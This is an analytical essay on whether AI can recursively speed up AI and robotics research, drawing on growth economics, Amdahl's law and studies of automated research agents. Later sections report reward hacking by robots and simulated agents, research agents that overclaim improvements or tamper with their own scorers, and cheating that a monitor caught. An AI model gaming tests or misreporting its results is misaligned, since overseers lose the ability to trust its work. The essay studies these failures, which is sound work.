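Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model by the economist Charles Jones. Let $A$ be the level that a technology has reached. For an AI algorithm, $A = 2$ could mean that it gets the same result as the original with half the computing. Let $R$ be research effort, which combines the work of people and AI with the experiments they run. The amount of progress per year is then

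$$\dot{A} = c\,R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ sets how much extra effort helps, and $\beta$ sets how quickly progress gets harder. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$g = \frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{c\,R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is above zero and effort stays the same, the growth rate falls as $A$ rises. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Steady exponential growth requires effort to keep growing.

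*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The cheap computing behind robot learning therefore depended on a rapidly growing research effort. Estimating $\beta$ for robotics would be hard because the field has no agreed unit of progress to use as $A$.

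AI changes the model because better technology can now add to the research effort. Suppose

$$R = H A^{\sigma}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad g = c\,H^{\lambda} A^{\lambda\sigma - \beta}$$

where $H$ stands for the inputs from outside the loop, such as human researchers, and a 1% rise in $A$ adds about $\sigma$% to research effort. With $H$ fixed, growth accelerates if $\lambda\sigma$ is greater than $\beta$, stays exponential if they are equal, and fades if $\lambda\sigma$ is smaller. The table shows what this means when $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

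| What each doubling of $A$ does to research effort | $\sigma$ | Months for the first three doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12, 24, 48 | Fades |
| Raises it by half | 0.58 | 12, 16, 21 | Fades |
| Doubles it | 1 | 12, 12, 12 | Stays exponential |
| Triples it | 1.58 | 12, 8, 5.3 | Accelerates |

In the second row, AI makes a large and growing contribution to research, and progress still slows down. So showing that AI helps to build better AI doesn't prove that progress will speed up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same condition as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. This number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and improvements compound when it is above 1. The corresponding ratio in the model here is $\lambda\sigma/\beta$. The paper also points out that the number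 can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and that progress can be very fast while it stays below 1.

In the last row, the doubling times add up to 36 months, so the model predicts infinitely many doublings within three years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than models like this imply, because it requires the time needed to go around the loop to rapidly approach zero. That looks very hard to achieve if each round includes building a robot, which took nearly two hours with toy bricks and can take weeks with custom parts. Growth could still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

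### When part of the work doesn't get faster

Suppose that a robotics project takes ten months, six for software and four for physical testing. If AI makes the software work $a$ times as fast and doesn't affect the share $s$ that goes to testing, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{a}}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl applied to programs that could run only partly in parallel. Here $s$ is 0.4. Doubling the speed of the software work makes the project 1.4 times as fast, and a tenfold increase makes it 2.2 times as fast. Infinitely fast software work would make the project $1/0.4$, or 2.5, times as fast, because the four months of testing would remain.

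It also weakens the feedback as AI gets better. At the start, speeding up the software work by 10% shortens the project by about 5%. Once the software work is ten times as fast, testing takes up 87% of the remaining time, and another 10% speedup in the software work shortens the project by only about 1%. In the growth model, this means $\sigma$ shrinks. A loop can therefore begin in the accelerating row of the table and end in one of the fading rows. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

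More robots or a better simulator could reduce the 40%. Four robots that split the testing perfectly would cut it to one month and raise the limit from 2.5 to 10. Real fleets do worse. ENPIRE's eight robots finished one job only 2.5 times as fast as a single robot, and the same speedup in testing would leave 1.6 months and a limit of about 6. A better simulator would turn some physical tests into software work. Moving three quarters of the tests into simulation would leave one month of physical testing, and the limit would again be 10. Combining this with four perfectly efficient robots would raise it to 40.

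An inaccurate simulator can make matters worse. A third of the designs that passed in RoboBuilder's corrected simulator failed on the real course, and the team found this out only by building them. Faster software can also increase the amount of physical testing. If agents propose five times as many promising designs and each one needs a physical trial, the four months of trials become 20. So a robotics project can get past Amdahl's limit only if the simulator becomes more reliable as the agents get faster, or if someone keeps paying for more robots.

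### AI companies' own research

The feedback should be easiest to find in AI research itself, where most tests run on computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous, but more than 90% was at least at the level below "leads", where AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.

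Claude also did the measuring. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) describes how one agent searched internal messages and documents for about 15,000 research and engineering tasks, another looked into how each was done, and a third rated the AI's contribution on a six-level scale. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic itself names the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method as risks. The ratings may well give Claude too much credit, but a consistent bias wouldn't explain a rise from 1% to 26% in half a year.

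The larger problem is that the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If 26% of the work took no time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, if the tasks it leads were not delaying other work.

Figures for code have the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because some of the extra code may be a distraction, as it was for the beach-ball team that used Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the extra code has moved the bottleneck at Anthropic to the people who review it, which the company calls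 a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

### Progress at nearly twice the old rate

The best evidence of actual acceleration came on 5 November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to confidential research, staff interviews and results from unreleased models. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but calls that figure uncertain.

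This comes much closer than the 26% figure to showing a feedback loop, because it measures the rate of progress and tries to identify the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It also found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, and people still controlled the research.

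The result still doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Training compute could keep contributing without growing faster than before, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies were doubling or tripling each year. In the growth model, the outside inputs $H$ were rising the whole time. A single very useful tool would also produce one step up in the growth rate. The Indian Express adds that AI's contribution has grown over time, as it would if the loop were strengthening, but a few months of growth could also be the start of a spurt.

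Anthropic's employees thought AI had a far larger effect on their own work. Those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. If they were right and progress was only 1.9 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that AI hadn't sped up about half of what determines progress.

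The survey answers probably weren't right. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of an earlier Anthropic report, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. AI research also has a slow testing phase. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

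### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the loop could keep accelerating without more outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Their condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ that of research effort. Available estimates suggest that efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, so $g_A/g_R$ is about 1. A model gains about 6.5 index points when its effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, grows by a factor of about 2.7. The unknown is $\varepsilon$, the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. (In the earlier notation, $g_A/g_R$ estimates $\lambda/\beta$, and $6.5\varepsilon$ is $\sigma$.) The loop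 sustains itself if $\varepsilon$ is above $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

To estimate $\varepsilon$, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Spread over 16 points, this is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

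or 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

But an average over 16 points hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is increasing. The METR survey suggests the same. If productivity really doubled from one internal model to a later one, the gain would be above 15% per point as long as the models were less than about five points apart. That calculation overstates how much improvements speed up further improvements, because it assumes that research speeds up as much as people's work on individual tasks. If people work twice as fast but experiments take as long as before, the pace of research less than doubles.

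Two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration very loose in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. I.J. Good's "intelligence explosion" is therefore still possible in this model. But Good assumed it must follow once machines can design machines, and in the model that isn't true if $\beta$ is large enough.

The part of the paper most relevant to robots is its distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, which a computer can test quickly, without improving as fast at tasks that depend on scarce data. The feedback loop requires only the narrow capability, so AI research could accelerate for some time while robotics kept progressing at about the same pace.

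### The weak link between AI and robots

So far, better language models have contributed less to robotics than one might expect. The blogger ameliakmichael observes that robotics laboratories mostly scale up their own models on their own data, and use fairly small, freely available vision-language models to identify objects and interpret commands. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with 3 billion parameters. Once such a model can reliably recognise the objects on a table, a more advanced one doesn't necessarily make the robot better at picking them up.

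She argues that this could change suddenly. A sufficiently capable model might control robots itself, build simulators that model friction accurately, recover hand movements from existing video, or invent a better training method. Progress would then no longer depend on slowly collecting demonstrations, and forecasts based on today's scaling laws would be too pessimistic. She doubts this mainly because advanced robots might need more data than such a model could get without further collection in the real world. Possible evidence for this, in her view, is that coding agents haven't yet dramatically accelerated robotics, despite being so useful elsewhere.

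The link is already stronger for engineering work than for robot policies. Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog many times faster than novices did, and other agents have corrected simulators and rewritten the code around policies. These gains came from general-purpose models, so faster AI progress should make them grow faster too. But most of them were in software, and under Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that don't get faster limit how much the whole project can speed up.

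Better AI can improve robots, but this becomes a feedback loop only if better robots also lead to better AI. A robot that folds towels well doesn't write better algorithms, though it could earn money that its maker spends on research, or collect data that trains the next robot policy. To speed up AI in general, robots would mostly have to help produce what AI research uses, such as chips, power stations, data centres and laboratory experiments.

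In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strength of a loop is the product of its links. Take some made-up numbers. If AI that is 10% better makes robots 3% better, robots that are 10% better raise chip production by 1%, and 10% more chips make AI 5% better, then the strength of the loop is

$$0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.015$$

This adds almost nothing to a total that has to exceed 1. The middle link is the weakest here, which is probably realistic for now. Chip factories already move wafers automatically, and a slightly better general-purpose robot wouldn't make their machines work any faster. Robots that could build the factory and the power supply would matter much more.

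### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that physical production could eventually speed up its own growth too. Factories staffed by robots would build more robots and factories, which would build still more. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases. At first, AI directs human workers. Autonomous machines then take over the physical work, including making copies of themselves. In the last phase, machines build products with atomic precision.

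In the first phase, an AI system could raise output without robots by planning a factory and telling each worker what to do next. The physical economy might therefore start to speed up before robots are any good at general work. This avoids some of the problems of robot learning, but the number of workers limits how much output can grow this way.

The second phase removes that limit, and a standard formula from economics shows why it matters so much. If $K$ is the stock of machines and $L$ the number of workers, output is roughly

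$$Y = K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ at about one third. Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by a factor of only $2^{1/3}$, or 1.26. If robots can do everything that workers do, however, an economy can double both $K$ and $L$ by building machines. Output then doubles too, and so does the capacity to build the next generation.

Even if robot technology stopped improving, the number of robots could grow exponentially, so the difficulty of finding new ideas wouldn't stop this kind of growth. Research would only have to shorten the doubling time. That is at least one reason to take seriously Davidson and MacAskill's view that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

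The doubling time depends on how quickly a robot's work pays for another robot and the infrastructure it needs. Suppose a robot costs \$30,000 and needs another \$70,000 of factories, mines and power supply. If its work is worth \$50,000 a year after energy and repairs, and the owners reinvest everything, the system grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. Going from one million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, or about 17 years. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week, which would cut this to ten weeks. They also discuss the limits that natural resources would impose.

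### Time, materials and hands

None of these numbers applies to the robots of 2026. Humanoid production is growing quickly, but people and conventional machines make the robots. The second phase needs robots that can do almost every job in their own supply chain. If they did 95% of the work and the number of people doing the rest stayed the same, output could grow at most 20-fold. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to jobs instead of months. The last 5% would probably include the tasks robots handle worst, such as repairs and work with odd-shaped parts or loose cables.

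A long production chain also makes the loop slow. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect those loops to take longer than the loop through algorithms. People can use a new algorithm the day they find it, while a new factory has to wait for machines from suppliers that may already have full order books. Local opposition can also stop construction. It led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from The Economist.

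Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even a perfect control policy would be limited by present hardware. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, but NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can lift 9 kg and a well-known commercial hand only 4 kg. A Unitree robot hand has 94 touch sensors, less than 1% of the number of touch receptors in a human hand. Electric motors also scale down badly, which makes strong, quick fingers hard to build.

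Better parts will require new materials as well as better designs. The British research agency ARIA is funding teams working on a skin that conducts electricity in proportion to pressure, artificial muscles that contract under a current or fluid pressure, and magnetic replacements for gearboxes. AI could suggest materials and sensor layouts, and would probably reduce the number of prototypes. But its predictions depend partly on experimental data, and no simulation can yet replace testing how a sensor holds up after a month of intense use. Thinking faster doesn't shorten a month-long test, although testing a hundred versions at once would produce more results in the same time.

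One reader of the article replied that people learn to steer a remote-controlled robot within hours and can get it to clean a messy house. An AI as capable as a person should therefore be able to do the same with existing hardware. This is a strong argument against the view that robots need better hands to be useful. It suggests that poor control causes a large share of today's failures, which more capable AI could fix without new hardware. It doesn't show that these robots could build and maintain a chip factory, which is closer to what the industrial explosion would require.

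The loop might not depend on robots with hands. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* calls factories full of humanoids a naive picture of advanced automation, since the great gains of the Industrial Revolution came from machines that moved by themselves rather than from imitations of workers. If that is right, purpose-built machines could complete the loop, and the success rates of household robots would be a poor guide to when they might do so. Someone would still have to design and build those machines for each step of production, so the loop's speed would depend heavily on whether AI can do hardware engineering. In 2026, AI agents doing that work still needed people to assemble every prototype.

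## Where machine learning stops resembling human research

Forecasts of a feedback loop usually assume that machine learning and human research are the same kind of process. Both propose a change, test it and keep it if it works. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) calls this process "idea descent" when AI agents run it, after gradient descent, which trains a neural network by making many small changes in whichever direction improves the score.

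The analogy is attractive because machines can run far more tests. Suppose each of an engineer's ideas has a 10% chance of working, and there is time to test five of them. A machine's ideas are worse, with a 2% chance each, but it can test 100. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

which is 41% for the engineer and 87% for the machine.

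The game of Go is probably the best example. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how DeepMind's AlphaGo won a game against Lee Sedol in 2016 with a move that broke the conventions of expert play. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, played against itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner openings, which people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some for new ones that top players now study.

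Go was a good example for Sutton because practice games are easy to run and the rules determine exactly who won. A strategy that wins in training also wins in a match. Engineering problems rarely have all three advantages.

### Choosing the question

Researchers often decide that they are measuring the wrong thing, but a reinforcement learning algorithm can't make that judgment about its reward. Song and colleagues' racing drone, for example, coped with realistic physics only after they changed its reward, and more training on the old reward wouldn't have produced that change.

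One reply is that a program can search without a fixed goal. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a simulated humanoid earned rewards for new ways of moving. The researchers wanted gaits with every possible amount of foot contact, but had assumed zero contact was impossible. The robot fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. Nobody had thought of this gait, but people had chosen to vary foot contact and had removed the rule that ended an attempt when the robot fell.

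Language-model agents can also write their own research questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a test of this in five runs, under rules the researchers fixed in advance. Other AI systems reviewed the five papers, but their ratings weren't calibrated against human decisions, so they are weak evidence that the questions were good. People still choose the questions in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of 15 open research problems. An author of each original paper proposes the direction for follow-up work and sets the conditions for success.

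This difference matters less in engineering than in science, because a customer often supplies the goal. But someone still has to turn a goal like "useful in a kitchen" into a test that a robot can pass or fail.

### Learning from a few costly trials

A pass-or-fail result contains at most one bit of information. Finding the right explanation for a failure among 1,000 equally likely ones therefore takes at least

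$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10$$

tests, even if each test rules out half of the remaining explanations. An engineer who watches a robot drop a cup might see the cause the first time. Hwangbo and colleagues could correct their simulator with a few minutes of recordings because they knew that the motors were the part to measure.

Automated research has so far worked best when each trial takes little time and computing power. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of language models. Each trial took about half an hour on one GPU, and the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Testing that many methods on a physical robot, at two hours each, would take one technician more than a year and a half. Chen and colleagues expect their approach to slow down on harder problems, because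 some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days.

Learning doesn't always need so many trials. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, describes a system called HIL-SERL that learns precise manipulation on real robots within a few hours, with near-perfect success. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to make a mistake, and the corrections become training data. This greatly reduces the number of trials, but it does so partly by using a person's understanding of what is going wrong.

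### When the test is wrong

Reward hacking happens when an AI system finds an unintended way to earn reward. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, a robot claw was supposed to grasp objects. People compared short video clips of its attempts, and training rewarded the behaviour they preferred. The robot learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

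Simulators have similar weaknesses. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and walls. The seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall. RoboBuilder's early designs, which worked only in simulation, may be a milder case of the same problem.

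World models add another risk, because a policy can learn to exploit their errors. Dharna and colleagues describe a policy that practised inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. It found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, which wouldn't have worked in the real game. XSoma's walking policy also practised inside a world model, which is one more reason to test it on a real robot.

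A larger search can make a flawed test more misleading. Suppose 150 designs are equally good, and each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 150 scores will be about 13 points too high on average. A search that keeps the highest score therefore selects for lucky errors as well as good designs, and the error it selects tends to grow as it tries more designs. Systematic errors, such as a simulator that overestimates grip, are worse because repeating the test doesn't reveal them.

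Wan and colleagues found that verifiers, the tests used to judge results, become less credible as their verdicts take less effort to obtain and come earlier and more often. A person's judgement is closest to the purpose of the task, but it takes a lot of effort to obtain. A policy's own confidence takes almost no effort to read, but it reflects the policy more than the result. A strategy that depends on huge numbers of trials therefore pushes robot developers towards the least credible verifiers.

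Research agents have this problem too. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) evaluates agents from the records of their work and finds that only 16–29% of the improvements they claim are real. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studies agents that can read and modify the program that scores them. The hacks it describes are often multi-step programs.

Human researchers also exaggerate and pick their best runs. Good safeguards can help a lot. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from their agents and had another AI check the code before each trial. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method for another chance at a lucky score. The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only the cheating that the monitoring AI caught.

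### Getting stuck on the first idea

The calculation for 100 ideas assumed that they succeed or fail independently. If they are all versions of one bad idea, the hundredth test adds very little.

Cai and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, found that this happens to agents on long tasks. They ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem. The runs levelled off at scores from 68 to 100, and the gaps remained after much more computing. To see why, the researchers had a language model judge which solutions took similar approaches, and used its judgements to map the solutions. Those from a single run mostly stayed in one region, which the researchers call an "idea basin". The agents kept refining what they had, even when other runs had found something much better.

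The remedy, called fork-and-flush, is to run four copies of the agent at the start and again at two fixed points later on. At the later points, each copy keeps all the files produced so far but loses the conversation that led to them. The copies work separately for a while, then the one with the highest score continues alone.

Cai and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks, from packing shapes to tracing the source of groundwater pollution. They put each task's scores on a common scale and gave every method the same budget. The average was 0.78 for fork-and-flush, 0.47 for a single long run, and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs, which makes the improvements 66% and 44%. By the paper's figures, the discarded copies use up roughly half of the budget, so the agents had been wasting a lot of effort on refinement. On 11 of the tasks, the team also tested the two parts separately:

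| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.45 |
| Clear the conversation only | 0.55 |
| Copy the agent only | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.71 |

A fresh start doesn't reliably produce a new idea. In one run on the shape-packing task, three of the four copies stayed with the old approach. The fourth switched to a different one and finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

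Engineers also get attached to their first idea, and Cai and colleagues didn't test any engineers, so their study doesn't show whether this separates machines from people. There is some evidence of a difference in product design. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that people working without AI came up with the most varied product ideas, although better prompts made the ideas of GPT-4o, an older model, much more varied. Variety also isn't always useful. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) used the same basic technique, and agents that explored more widely did no better.

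Stronger models won't necessarily reduce the variation between runs. Cai and colleagues gave three small models logic puzzles of increasing size, and repeated runs differed most when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver. The runs hardly differed on puzzles that were very easy or far too hard. Cai and colleagues expect the variation to persist because researchers will give better models harder problems. That seems plausible for research, but a robotics team with a fixed task would get more consistent results as the task became easy for its agents.

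### Gains that don't transfer

A method can improve a score without cheating and still not improve much else. For example, one of π0.5's high scores on the LIBERO benchmark fell sharply after a single change to the simulated robot's hardware.

Chen and colleagues designed their scoring to prevent this. For each unwanted behaviour, the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. If $s_b$ is the trained model's score on benchmark $b$ and $s_b^0$ the original model's, the share of the possible improvement achieved is

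$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}, \qquad G = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\right)^{1/n}$$

and the agents tried to raise $G$. A method that achieves 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 40%, but its $G$ is zero.

This seems to have worked. The top-scoring methods also improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise. So automated research can produce improvements that transfer, as long as the tests are varied enough. But people had chosen and checked those tests, and the methods might still have harmed abilities that nobody measured.

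### One model, two very different results

Two studies from August 2026 gave research tasks to agents that used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and reached almost opposite results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had six days, \$3,000 of language-model use and access to GPUs to write its own paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

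The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and solved nearly every technical problem without help. This surprised the study's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The literature reviews also impressed the original authors, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

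The agent's problems began when those hypotheses failed. One question was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests with artificial data. It used the remaining 110 hours or so to defend the claim that no such method could work. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected its drafts, and it responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated this task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw most of the same failures.

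Chen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, improved behaviour in all ten areas they worked on, including deception and giving in to harmful requests. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for their best ideas, with up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the areas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, some agents started from a human idea, and they did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

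A clear measure probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues' agents found out after each half-hour trial whether a change had helped and which benchmark was still lagging, so they could improve in many small steps. Kirgis and colleagues' agents mostly had written reviews. These included many of the flaws that the human experts later named, but mixed them with minor complaints. The verdict was nearly always a rejection, so it gave the agents little sign of which revisions were improvements.

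The studies differed in other ways too. Making a small language model behave better is an easier goal than writing a paper for a top conference. Chen and colleagues' agents worked in teams of five, shared their results and started each attempt with a fresh conversation, which is close to fork-and-flush. A better-controlled experiment would give agents the question about changed data twice, once with a good benchmark for detection methods and once without. If the benchmark made them succeed, people would still have done an important part of the research by building it.

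Kirgis and colleagues' evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team also discloses that some members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Their results are best read as evidence about where agents fail, not how often.

Clear measures also protect the people who rely on the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard to check, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Physical robots offer some protection, because a gripper that doesn't hold a cup securely will eventually drop it.

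### What coding agents change

Much of this contrast applies to older machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts numbers to raise a score. A coding agent can read papers, form hypotheses, watch a video of a failure and write its own verifier, as ENPIRE's agents did with human guidance. This looks much more like research, and it weakens some of the differences more than others.

Getting stuck looks like the most temporary problem, since copying an agent and deleting its conversation already helps. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could have started again with fresh helpers but rarely did, possibly because of their training or instructions. Agents need fewer trials when they can work out from one recording why a robot failed. The remaining trials slow human engineers too, and by Amdahl's law they limit how much agents can speed up a project. Poor transfer also affects both agents and human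 engineers, and varied tests reduce it.

Agents can already pick reasonable hypotheses once someone else has set the question. There is much less evidence that they can tell when a question is worth asking, or when an answer is good enough to stop.

The weak verifier is the most persistent problem, and more capable agents could make it worse. An agent can read the verifier and look for flaws to exploit, while an algorithm that adjusts numbers can exploit only the flaws it finds by chance. Letting the agent write the verifier doesn't remove the problem, because the agent can make the same mistake in both the verifier and the policy. If it wrongly believes that a cable is connected once the plug touches the socket, the verifier will count mere contact as a success, and the error will stay hidden until someone tries to turn on the computer.
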